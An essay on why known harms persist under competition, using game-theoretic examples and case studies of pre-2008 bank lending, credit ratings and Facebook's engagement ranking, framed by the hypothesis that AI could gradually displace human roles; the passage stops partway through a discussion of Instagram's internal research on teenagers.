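# Known harms that competition kept going, and what they suggest about AI replacing people

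## How a known harm can persist under competition

Some harmful practices have continued for years after the people running them, or their governments, acknowledged the harm. Examples include risky bank lending before 2008, social media built to hold attention, greenhouse gas emissions and the routine use of antibiotics in farm animals. Those involved have often argued that whoever stops first loses to rivals who carry on. Citigroup's chief executive gave this reason in 2007 when he said the bank was "still dancing". For the same reason, people might not stop artificial intelligence (AI) from eroding human roles (the work, decisions and public functions that give people income and influence), even if they see it happening and dislike it.

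Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues doubt that noticing the process would be enough to stop it. They argue that decision-makers will face pressure to replace people, and that those who resist will eventually lose out to those who do not.

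Many people already dislike AI, at least in the United States. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that eight in ten US adults want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it. People lose nothing by holding such opinions, but a company that acts on them faces competitive pressure, which is the loss of customers, staff, capital or power that it expects if it stops a practice while its rivals continue.

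### A harm that the rivals share

The economist Thomas Schelling used ice hockey to explain this pressure in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). He began with a Newsweek report on why professionals still played without helmets after a stick had injured the brain of Teddy Green, a Boston player. One player told the magazine that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He said that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always favor such a rule when they vote in secret.

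In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one making the decision. A prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each actor does better by continuing a practice, no matter what the others do, yet all would do better if all stopped.

Suppose ten competing firms can each use a practice that earns the user $3 million a year but costs every one of the ten, including the user, $1 million. If all ten use it, each earns $3 million, bears $10 million in damage, and ends up $7 million worse off than if all had stopped. But each firm controls only its own use, which earns it $3 million and costs it $1 million. The damage from its rivals is the same whatever it decides, so it is $2 million better off continuing whether or not they stop. All ten managers can understand this and still continue. A regulator could reverse the choice by charging each user more than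 $2 million a year, and no firm would pay the charge once all had stopped.

Schelling also considered the size of the smallest group that gains by stopping even if everyone else carries on. Here it is four. If three firms stop, each still takes 7 in damage from the other seven and is no better off than before. If four stop, each ends at −6. The six that continue each end at −3, so they benefit more than the firms that stopped, and any one of the four could gain 2 by going back. A partial agreement can therefore benefit its members and still fall apart. Schelling concluded that cases like this need coercion, an enforceable contract or some way to make each actor's choice conditional on everyone else's.

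The economist Mancur Olson had already made the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common interest, even if they all agree on it, unless someone compels them or rewards them separately for taking part. In his example, every firm in a competitive industry wants a higher price, but each gains by selling more, so the price falls. A firm that foresees this and limits its output does even worse, because the price falls anyway and it has less to sell. Olson exempted small groups, where some voluntary restraint does occur, though usually less than would suit the members best. His argument therefore applies less strictly to five companies that can watch one another than to fifty thousand farmers.

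The trap is also easier to escape when firms compete year after year, because a firm that cheats on an agreement this year can expect its rivals to respond next year. Suppose the ten firms agree to stop, and all will resume for good if anyone cheats. A firm that cheats gains 2 in the first year and loses 7 in every later year. The agreement holds if each firm values next year's money at at least 2/9 of this year's, which most firms easily do. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, lists what this result requires: patient players, a game without a known end and conduct that everyone can observe. Dasdan also summarizes Elinor Ostrom's finding that small communities with clear boundaries, monitoring and graduated penalties have managed shared resources well. Dasdan thinks AI development does not meet these conditions. Whether or not that is right, showing that a situation has the payoffs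 of a prisoner's dilemma does not prove that the people in it cannot escape.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, worked out a version of the ten-firm problem for AI and jobs. Workers who lose their income spend less, so each layoff reduces sales across the whole sector. Replacing one worker saves a firm *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. The sector loses sales of

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

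where w is the wage, η is the share of the lost wage that a new job or public benefits replace, and λ is the share of income that workers spend in the sector. With N firms dividing sales equally, the firm that made the cut bears only ℓ/N. It therefore compares its saving with ℓ/N, while firms acting as one would compare it with the whole of ℓ.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with an AI that costs 30% of a worker's wage. Replaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay, and workers spend half their income in the sector. Each replacement then saves the firm 70% of the wage and reduces demand in the sector by 35% of the wage. In a market with very many firms, each automates twice as much as would maximize the firms' joint profit. With ten firms, each automates 1.9 times as much. Firms do this even if they foresee the lost demand, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever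 its rivals do. Of the remedies they examine, which include retraining, a universal basic income and voluntary agreements, only a tax on automation removes the excess.

These are deductions from assumptions, chiefly that much of the lost income stays lost. As the two economists acknowledge, new kinds of work have tended to replace the old in the past. The firms' shared interest is also limited. By the economists' numbers, firms that coordinated perfectly would still automate half as much as before, because that maximizes profit, and most of what the public dislikes about AI would remain.

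### A harm that falls on outsiders

The ten-firm example changes if the practice harms people outside the industry, such as neighbors, patients or people not yet born, instead of the firms. Each firm that uses it still earns 3 but does 10 in damage to outsiders. Each firm ends at 3 if all ten continue and at 0 if all stop. When all ten continue, outsiders lose 100 while the firms gain 30, so a stop would be worthwhile for society as a whole. But the firms are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because none of them has a financial reason to want a stop, even if every rival stops too.

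Competition still helps a known harm persist, but only because it makes the harm harder for a firm with scruples to avoid. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) explained this using child labor. When one firm hires children because they are cheaper than adults, it lowers its prices and its competitors' incomes fall. The competitors may dislike child labor as much as ever, but they have less money to spend on avoiding it, and in the harshest markets they must hire children too or close. A firm with wide margins can refuse and earn less. Shleifer's example is Nike, which earns enough from its brand that protests can persuade it to change. He expected moral appeals to fail where margins are thin.

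How much competition corrupts behavior in general is less clear than this account suggests. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues had 45 research teams each design an online experiment on the question, with 18,123 participants in total. On average, competition made behavior slightly worse, by about 0.09 of a standard deviation. Four designs gave strong evidence of a harmful effect and one gave strong evidence of a beneficial effect. The experiments measured how individuals behave while competing and could not measure whether a market drives out firms that behave well, so they do not settle the question for industries. Chen, Su and colleagues note that, in theory, competition could either increase or reduce misconduct by companies, since it can also raise the expected cost of misconduct. Shleifer himself thought competition would improve ethics in the long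 run by making societies richer and more willing to pay for ethical conduct.

### A rivalry over rank

Positional competition is rivalry in which an actor gains only relative to others, so the gains cancel once everyone does the same. The economist Robert Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, asks whether you would rather have a house of 4,000 square feet among houses of 6,000, or one of 3,000 among houses of 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. But most would rather have four weeks of vacation where others have six than two weeks where others have one. Frank argues that people therefore spend too much on houses and take too little leisure, much as two hostile states buy weapons that leave neither safer. *Social norms as positional arms control agreements* lists advertising wars, anabolic steroids and cram courses for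 college entrance tests as further examples.

Suppose each of the ten firms can pay 1 for an advertising campaign that takes 3 in business from the other nine, in equal parts. A firm that campaigns alone gains 2. If all ten campaign, each wins 3, loses 3 and is left 1 worse off because of what it paid. This too is a prisoner's dilemma, but it is harder to escape than the first, because firms that abstain lose business to every rival that continues. If three firms continue, each of the other seven loses 1, as much as if all ten had campaigned.

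| | Harm shared by the ten firms | Harm to outsiders | Campaigns that cancel out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's result if all continue | −7 | 3 | −1 |
| Each firm's result if all stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What a firm loses by stopping alone | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Smallest group that gains by stopping | 4 | none | 8 |
| Charge per firm that reverses the choice | above 2 | above 3 | above 2 |

These cases call for different remedies. Firms that share a harm have a reason to ask for a rule themselves, but they lack a way to hold one another to it. Inspections, contracts or a modest charge may be enough, and the rule can help even if only a minority follows it at first. When rank is at stake, a rule has to cover nearly everyone, because those it leaves out gain at the expense of those it covers. Frank prefers a tax, which he compares to the fees that governments charge for discharging waste.

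Neither approach helps outsiders if it depends on the industry's own interest. A voluntary pledge of restraint, which no outside body can enforce, would leave each signatory 3 worse off and bring it nothing. Someone, usually a government or a court, has to act for the people harmed. By Olson's reasoning, those people are badly placed to demand this because they are often numerous and scattered. Helping the firms organize could even make things worse. Schelling pointed out that people who solve their own dilemma may be conspirators setting up a monopoly or racketeers enforcing a code of silence.

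Real cases mix these structures. A polluter breathes some of its own smoke, and most of the smoke drifts elsewhere.

### Other reasons a known harm persists

Even the hockey players had more than one reason for not wearing helmets. Newsweek reported that Bobby Hull, the Chicago star, attributed it to vanity. Many players believed that a helmet would make them play worse, and others feared ridicule. After seeing Green's injury, Don Awrey said he would start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that people who watched Boston's games on television knew he had not. A league rule would have addressed several of these motives at once, because players would not look timid for wearing a helmet the league required. The players' support for a rule is therefore weaker evidence of a competitive trap than it first appears.

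The same caution applies to companies and governments. At least four other explanations can account for why a harm continues after a warning. The people in charge may not have believed the warning. They may have believed it but profited from the harm and not cared. Experts may have disagreed about the harm, so that waiting was defensible at the time. Or a powerful minority that stood to lose from reform may have blocked a rule that most of the industry might have accepted. This kind of blocking can combine with competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that gain from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

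An executive who does not care about a harm has good reason to say that competitors left no choice, and outsiders cannot easily check the claim. Those who resist competitive pressure often survive. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi observes that many modern countries keep up practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. Assadi also argues that competition between communities spread farming across the world although early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, and almost nobody would have chosen that outcome. But Stone Age communities had no means of coordinating across the globe, so their failure to stop the spread of farming is weak evidence about what people with governments and treaties can do.

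Four questions help to tell the explanations apart in a particular case:

- Who knew about the harm, what did they know, and when?
- What evidence shows that competition caused the delay?
- What else could explain it?
- What finally changed?

A harm counts as recognized only from the date when the people causing it, or an official body, acknowledged it. Delay before then may be due to ignorance. What people did is better evidence than what they said about whether competition kept the harm going. Competition is a more convincing cause if firms that stopped early lost business, if firms with comfortable margins behaved better, or if managers privately sought a rule that would bind both them and their rivals. The lack of such a request proves little when the harm falls on outsiders, because even a firm under intense pressure then has no financial reason to want the rule.

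A ban that covers every firm stops both those that felt trapped by competition and those that never cared about the harm. If a practice disappears soon after a ban, the ban probably worked, but that doesn't show why the practice lasted as long as it did. Explaining the delay requires other evidence, such as internal documents, votes, lobbying records and what happened to whoever stopped first.

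## Bank lending and credit ratings before 2008

On July 9, 2007, Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, told the Financial Times that his bank was "still dancing". He was talking about loans for company buyouts, and Barry Popik's *We have to dance until the music stops* gives the headline as "Citigroup chief stays bullish on buy-outs". Prince expected matters to become complicated when cheap money ran out, but said that until then "you've got to get up and dance". According to Time, he denied that Citigroup was pulling back. He also did not expect the turmoil in subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit, to stop the boom.

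Many people later took the remark as a confession about mortgages. Prince objected to this at a public hearing in April 2010, as RealClearMarkets' *Commissioners Blast 2 Former Top Executives at Citigroup* (2010) reported. He said he saw the danger in the buyout loans but not in Citigroup's mortgage securities.

### What Prince saw and what he missed

In a buyout, a private-equity firm buys a company largely with borrowed money, which the company then has to repay. Banks arrange these "leveraged" loans and try to sell most of them to investors. By 2007 the private-equity firms had pushed the banks into terms that Prince considered bad for lenders. In March 2010 he told investigators from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up to find the causes of the crisis, that no large bank could stop making such loans on its own (*Interview of Charles O. Prince*, 2010). He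 said he also couldn't call his counterparts and propose that they all stop, because lawyers would have told him he would go to jail. The banks' situation resembled a prisoner's dilemma, and antitrust law barred them from solving it by agreement.

In June 2007, Prince attended a dinner for Wall Street chief executives at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, along with Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary. Paulson wrote in his memoir that Prince asked whether regulators could order the banks not to take all these risks. Prince confirmed this to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission and said he had meant the buyout loans. When he mentioned the request again at the April 2010 hearing, the finance blog Naked Capitalism asked to see the evidence, and Paulson's memoir provides some. Because Prince made the request before the losses, when he had no failure to excuse, it is better evidence of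 competitive pressure than anything he said in 2010.

At the hearing, Prince compared a securities business to a baseball team whose players have no contracts and can leave any day. The NZ Herald reported his testimony that if he had told his bankers to stay out of a business for a year, he could not have expected to have anyone left. He also feared losing market share.

But the buyout loans are a poor example of a known harm that lasted for years. About two weeks after Prince's remark, and about a month after the dinner, banks gave up trying to sell roughly $20 billion of debt for the buyouts of the carmaker Chrysler and the pharmacy chain Alliance Boots, according to Naked Capitalism's *Financial Times on State of LBO Finance* (2007). Investors had ended the boom in these loans before any regulator acted.

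Citigroup's mortgage losses came from a different part of the bank. Investment banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold layers of securities backed by the repayments. Losses hit the lowest layer first and the highest last. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, pooled layers of existing securities and was itself divided into layers. Rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower or security is to default, gave the top layers their highest grade, AAA. The NZ Herald reported that Citigroup kept $43 billion of these top layers on its own books and had to write off $30 billion of it.

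Prince told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he first heard of these holdings in September 2007. In June, Citigroup staff had left them out of the bank's total subprime exposure in a presentation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), because the rating agencies put the chance of default below 0.01%. Tom Maheras, the executive in charge of trading, insisted into October that Citigroup would never lose a penny on them. Prince said knowing earlier would have changed nothing, because $40 billion of AAA-rated paper on a $2 trillion balance sheet "would not in any way have excited my attention".

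If Prince saw the danger in buyout loans but could not stop making them, as he testified, competition explains why Citigroup continued. He also testified that nobody senior saw a danger in the AAA securities, and if that is true, there was no known harm for competition to prolong. Both accounts suited him, since they excused him for continuing the loans and for missing the danger in the securities. However, New York Fed supervisors found that Citigroup's senior managers did not fully appreciate the market risk of either the buyout loans or the CDO holdings, according to 2007 minutes quoted by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

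People lower down knew more about the mortgages. Richard Bowen, a chief underwriter in Citigroup's mortgage business, told the Commission he had found in June 2006 that as many as 60% of the loans the bank was buying from other lenders failed its standards. In October of that year, federal bank supervisors issued guidance on the risks of interest-only loans and of mortgages on which the debt could grow. By then at the latest, less than a year before the market collapsed, an official body had recognized that some common mortgages were dangerous.

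### How competition loosened lending

A lender that keeps a mortgage loses money if the borrower defaults, but by the early 2000s most subprime lenders sold their loans within weeks. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) cites ample evidence that such lenders screened subprime borrowers less carefully. Prince thought the investment banks that bought and repackaged the loans had somewhat more reason to care about their quality, because the banks wanted to stay in business and keep a good reputation.

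Once lenders no longer bore most of the losses, they competed by relaxing their terms. Naked Capitalism describes British lenders that raised the maximum mortgage to three and a half or four times the borrower's income, and eventually to six. A bank that kept to the old limit lost business to its competitors, and its shareholders could see this.

A lender that matches its rivals' terms can end up with looser standards than any of them. Suppose one lender accepts a 5% deposit but requires proof of income, while another requires a 20% deposit but no proof of income. A third lender that matches the easier term of each will accept a 5% deposit with no proof of income. Countrywide, then the largest US mortgage lender, had a policy of matching whatever its competitors offered. According to a 2009 SEC complaint, its chief risk officer warned colleagues that the company seemed to have let whichever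 lender had the most liberal credit standards set its own.

Pay reinforced this because brokers and loan officers were generally paid when a loan closed, and traders received bonuses based on each year's results, while losses took several years to appear. Investors put similar pressure on senior executives. Foley (2010), in *The bankers who couldn't stop dancing*, points out that investors compared the investment banks' results every quarter. He thought executives at Citigroup, UBS and Merrill Lynch entered mortgage derivatives late partly because they feared shareholders would oust them for falling behind.

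Lenders that held back did lose business. Wells Fargo refused to sell mortgages whose balance could grow, and in its annual report for 2007 it estimated that it had lost two to four percentage points of market share between 2003 and 2006 as a result. JPMorgan Chase cut its subprime holdings from late 2006 and stayed largely out of the CDO business, so the fees went to rivals. But neither bank collapsed for lack of customers or staff, and in 2008 both were strong enough to buy failing competitors. Their experience supports Prince's claim that abstaining was costly, but not his claim that it was impossible, at least for a large bank with other sources of profit.

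### Choosing among rating agencies

Investors could have limited this loosening by refusing to buy poor loans, but most relied on ratings. The bank that arranged a security chose the agencies that rated it and paid their fees.

Before an agency gives the top layer of a mortgage pool an AAA rating, it decides how large a cushion of lower layers that layer needs. Suppose a $1 billion pool needs a cushion of 18%, and three agencies honestly estimate it at 16%, 18% and 20%. Their estimates are right on average. The arranger can sell $800 million of AAA securities under the strictest estimate and $840 million under the most lenient. Investors accept lower interest on AAA securities, so the arranger earns more with the most lenient agency and hires that one. If buyers insist on two ratings, the arranger drops only the strictest agency. Either way, the ratings investors see are too generous on average,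 and an agency that keeps losing business has a reason to reconsider its estimates.

The growth of Fitch offers a test of whether such competition lowers quality. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) had long dominated the ratings business when Fitch, a much smaller agency, began expanding through mergers in the late 1990s. Fitch gained more ground in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave to companies and their bonds as Fitch's share changed. Where Fitch grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings tracked bond yields less closely and predicted default less well. Higher ratings alone could mean that the companies had become safer, but that should not have made the ratings worse at telling good borrowers from bad.

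Researchers dispute this finding. Fitch did not enter industries at random, and something else about an industry could have both attracted Fitch and raised the industry's ratings. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) repeated the test with controls for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and rating levels. Both studies also concern corporate bonds, which thousands of companies issue, and most of those companies routinely get ratings from both Moody's and S&P. By contrast, a handful of investment banks arranged most mortgage securities, so each bank could take away a great deal of an agency's income at once.

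The best evidence on mortgage securities comes from inside Moody's, which the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission used as a case study in its final report of January 2011. Moody's revenue from rating mortgage securities and similar products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, or from 33% to 44% of the company's total revenue. Gary Witt, a former managing director, told the Commission that investment bankers threatened all the time to use Fitch and S&P for their next deal. Eric Kolchinsky, another former managing director, said that a manager asked him to explain a small loss of market share even as the market was collapsing in 2007. The company's leaders denied that they had traded quality for business.

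In 2006 Moody's gave AAA ratings to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of that year's AAA mortgage securities. This does not by itself prove that competition was to blame, because Moody's also used models that gave little weight to a nationwide fall in house prices, a mistake that an agency without rivals could have made too. The testimony shows that analysts felt pressure to be lenient, but nobody has established how many of the failed ratings would have been lower without that pressure.

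Other parties besides the arranging bank also liked high ratings. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the complaint that ratings quality had "surprisingly few friends", because issuers wanted high ratings and investors did not want downgrades. Many pension funds and insurers could hold only highly rated securities, so a downgrade could force them to sell. A careful producer in an ordinary market can hope that buyers will pay for quality, but many buyers of these securities preferred not to hear bad news.

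### Rajan's warning

Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, described much of this danger two years before the crisis. He presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* in August 2005 at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He began his argument by noting that investors judge fund managers and bankers by comparing their returns with those of their peers.

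Rajan thought this encouraged managers to raise their returns by taking risks that rarely go wrong and that investors cannot easily see. A position might earn $10 million a year for nine years and lose $200 million in the tenth. Over the decade it loses $110 million, but a manager who receives a yearly bonus does well in nine of the ten years and may have left before the loss. Rajan thought managers also had a reason to copy one another, because a manager who loses money when everybody else does is seldom blamed. He warned that the two behaviors reinforce each other when asset prices are rising, and that banks might then be unable to supply money when markets needed it.

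The paper got a mostly cool reception from an audience that had gathered partly to honor Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as chairman of the Federal Reserve. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the premise of the paper largely misguided. Donald Kohn, a Fed governor, defended Greenspan's view that new financial products had made the system more resilient by spreading risk.

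Senior officials had heard the argument by 2005, but few accepted it. Rajan had described a weakness in the system without predicting a date or singling out subprime mortgages. Greenspan's defenders could point to 20 years in which markets had recovered quickly from shocks. The failure to act after Jackson Hole therefore seems to have come more from disagreement among experts than from officials giving in to competitive pressure.

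### What bankers believed

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions" in the years before the collapse. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people who put CDOs together called their contents garbage. But lawyers went looking for such emails, and they come only from people who wrote something memorable. Cheng and colleagues used a more representative measure of what bankers believed, their own home purchases and sales.

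"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" studied 400 mid-level managers who worked on mortgage securities, sampled from the attendance list of the securitization industry's main conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. The sample deliberately included many managers from the firms most involved in the crisis. The paper compared them with 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers of similar age and location who did not practice real estate law. It used public records to find when each person had bought and sold homes between 2000 and 2010.

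In 2004–2006, the managers bought second homes and moved to more expensive ones more readily than the comparison groups, especially in Southern California, where the bubble was larger than around New York. If they had known that a crash was coming, they should have sold homes in those years, or at least avoided buying more. Their housing investments performed significantly worse than those of the analysts and lawyers. People who sold mortgage securities did particularly badly, as did people at firms whose shares later fell most. After 2006, the managers sold an unusual number of the homes they had bought in 2004–2006, which suggests that they had expected their high incomes to last.

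Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the study's premise flimsy because people who had bet against the housing market also bought large homes. Its example was the founder of Magnetar, a hedge fund that profited when CDOs failed. Someone with a very large income may want a mansion whatever happens to its price. Cheng and colleagues had tried to allow for this by looking at second homes and comparing the price of each purchase with the buyer's income. They found little sign that the managers bought more cautiously relative to their income than the others did, though they describe the income data as noisy.

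A more serious limit is that the managers did not live in houses with subprime mortgages. A banker could believe that the loans in a particular pool were bad and still expect house prices in Greenwich or Santa Monica to hold up. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure beliefs about subprime lending and could not see whether people had hedged their homes with other investments. They also allow that bad incentives may have produced the optimism, since people paid to sell mortgage securities may find it easy to believe in them. Their evidence counts strongly against the idea that most of these managers foresaw a national crash, but it does little to show whether they knew that individual loans were bad.

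Chief executives also put their own money at risk. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2009) found that the heads of US banks did not reduce their holdings of their own banks' shares before or during the crisis, and found no evidence that they had hedged them. They lost very large sums as a result. Banks whose chief executives' interests were closely aligned with shareholders' did no better than others, and by some measures did worse. These findings are hard to reconcile with the theory that executives knowingly wrecked their banks for personal gain.

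It fits better with executives taking risks that their shareholders wanted and that they themselves thought reasonable. But individual executives can differ from the average. Angelo Mozilo, the head of Countrywide, wrote in April 2006 that he had never seen a more "toxic" product than one of his company's subprime loans. The SEC alleged that he sold nearly $140 million of Countrywide shares from late 2006 to late 2007 without telling investors what he knew. He settled the case in 2010 without admitting wrongdoing.

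Holding on to shares is also weaker evidence of innocence than it looks. An executive who sells heavily alarms investors, and many had already taken out large sums. An executive who gains in every good year can lose a fortune in the crash and still come out ahead. The legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk and two colleagues studied Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that failed in 2008. They calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns had together received about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales since 2000, and the top five at Lehman about $1 billion. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* cites their work as part of an unresolved debate about pay, and *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* likewise sets the findings of Fahlenbrach and Stulz against the view that pay led executives to take excessive risks.

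Some people knew that particular loans were bad, and a few executives knew that particular products were, but very few seem to have expected those loans to bring down the banking system. Competition pressed the people who knew to carry on, as Prince's request for an order shows. It probably also kept others from knowing, because it weakened the ratings and lending standards they used to judge whether a security was safe.

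### New rules and their loosening

The public paid for much of the damage. According to Wilmarth's *Citigroup*, the bank wrote down more than $130 billion between mid-2007 and the end of 2009, and the federal government gave it $45 billion of new capital and $500 billion of guarantees and other help. The risk of a bank's collapse was an externality, because its staff and shareholders would not bear the whole cost.

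The main international response was Basel III, a set of standards that bank supervisors from the leading economies agreed on in 2010. It requires banks to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Basel III raised the minimum for common equity from 2% to 4.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5%. Most large banking countries promised to adopt the standards, so no bank had to meet them while its main foreign rivals were exempt.

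In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 addressed several of the practices that had led from careless lending to AAA ratings. It required mortgage lenders to check that borrowers could repay, and it required firms that packaged loans into securities to keep 5% of the risk, with an exemption for the safest mortgages. It also created an office at the SEC to inspect rating agencies. But issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities, a practice that had caused much of the pressure on those agencies. Smaller agencies such as DBRS Morningstar and Kroll have since taken business in mortgage securities from the three large ones.

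In 2013, regulators did for buyout loans roughly what Prince had asked for in 2007. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told banks to be wary of loans that left a company with debts of more than six times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. Large banks cut back after the agencies clarified the guidance in late 2014, but it did not cover nonbank lenders. Economists at the New York Fed found that these lenders took over much of the business and borrowed from banks to do so, which returned part of the risk to the banks.

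Banks had long used competition as an argument against regulation. When Citicorp and Travelers merged to form Citigroup in 1998, supporters said US banks needed to offer insurance and securities as well as loans to keep up with European and Asian rivals. Wilmarth recounts that advocates repeated this argument the following year, when Congress repealed the Depression-era law that had separated commercial banks from securities firms.

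Governments used similar arguments when they began to loosen the rules written after the crisis. In January 2025 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed the last part of Basel III by a year, to January 2027, citing competitiveness, growth and the need to see what the United States would do. In June 2025 the European Commission delayed its rules on trading risk to the same date so that European banks would not face stricter requirements than their American and British rivals. US regulators had proposed in 2023 to raise large banks' capital requirements by about 16%, but they retreated under pressure from the industry and adopted neither the original plan nor a milder version. The international agreement protected each country from being undercut only as long as each expected the others to carry it out.

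Regulators have also relaxed some rules mainly for reasons other than competition. In November 2025 the three US agencies eased a limit on how much the largest banks can borrow, mainly because they thought it discouraged banks from trading government bonds. They estimated that the change, which took effect in April 2026, would lower capital requirements by less than 2% for the parent companies but by more than a quarter for their main banking subsidiaries.

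The reversal on buyout loans concerned competition, this time from lenders outside the banking system. On December 5, 2025, the Comptroller's office and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew the 2013 guidance. They said it had been too restrictive and had driven lending to firms they did not regulate. They were right that the business had moved. Extending the limits to those firms would have addressed the same complaint, but the agencies had no authority over them, and only Congress could have granted it.

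## Social media built to maximize engagement

Facebook's own researchers repeatedly warned its managers about the effects of its ranking system, whereas few bankers seem to have foreseen the crash of 2008. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021 and also owns Instagram, earns nearly all its money from advertising, and it can show people more advertisements the longer they stay. Like its main rivals, it therefore relies on engagement optimization, which means choosing what users see to maximize the time, clicks or reactions they give.

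### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens Facebook, the software collects the posts that person could see, often more than a thousand. Models trained on past behavior estimate how likely the person is to like each post, comment on it or share it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

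The company's staff choose how much weight each kind of interaction gets. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that under the weights Facebook adopted in 2018, a like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction for 5 and a substantial comment for 30.

The formula gives a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a long comment 30, whether the comment is friendly or furious. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's vacation photo, a 2% chance of giving it an emoji reaction and a 0.5% chance of writing a long comment. The photo scores 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.45. For a political insult the chances are 5%, 6% and 3%, so it scores 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.90 = 1.25 and appears above the photo.

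Other platforms use similar formulas. In the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, the chance that a user would like a post had a weight of 0.5, the chance of a reply 13.5, and the chance of a report −369. *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (Smith, 2021) describes an internal TikTok document with a formula that also includes expected viewing time, so TikTok can learn from people who watch without liking or commenting.

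People sometimes react to posts they don't want to see. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking picked for about 800 users with the newest posts from accounts those users followed. The ranked posts contained more anger and hostility toward political opponents. Users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but they did not prefer the ranked political posts.

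### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favor posts that started conversations between friends and relatives over videos and news that people viewed passively. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to spend it better. According to the internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz obtained, a second motive was that users had been commenting and posting less during 2017, and staff feared that they would eventually leave.

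Facebook's researchers soon reported that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and shares. One Polish party told the company that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. Data scientists wrote that misinformation and violent or abusive material were especially common among reshared posts. People inside the company had recognized the harm by 2019 at the latest.

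Managers acted on part of this advice. They removed the extra weight that the system gave to posts about health and politics that were likely to spread through long chains of resharing. In April 2020 staff proposed doing the same for other subjects. According to an employee's meeting notes, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to adopt it if it noticeably reduced engagement. A company spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions.

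Facebook was also slow to make a change that turned out not to reduce user activity. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) reported that from 2017 the company counted an angry-face reaction as five likes. Staff questioned this early on, and in 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation or abuse. Facebook lowered the reaction's weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and they were as active as before. Managers could not be sure of this in advance, but they could have tested it years earlier.

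### What Meta learned about teenagers

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, had copied before she left. A 2019 slide said that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. According to a March 2020 presentation, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

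Facebook replied that these questions went only to teenagers who already had the problem. It said that on 11 of the 12 issues in the survey, all except body image, struggling girls said more often that Instagram helped than that it hurt. The company was also right that such a survey cannot establish cause, because people are poor judges of what makes them unhappy.

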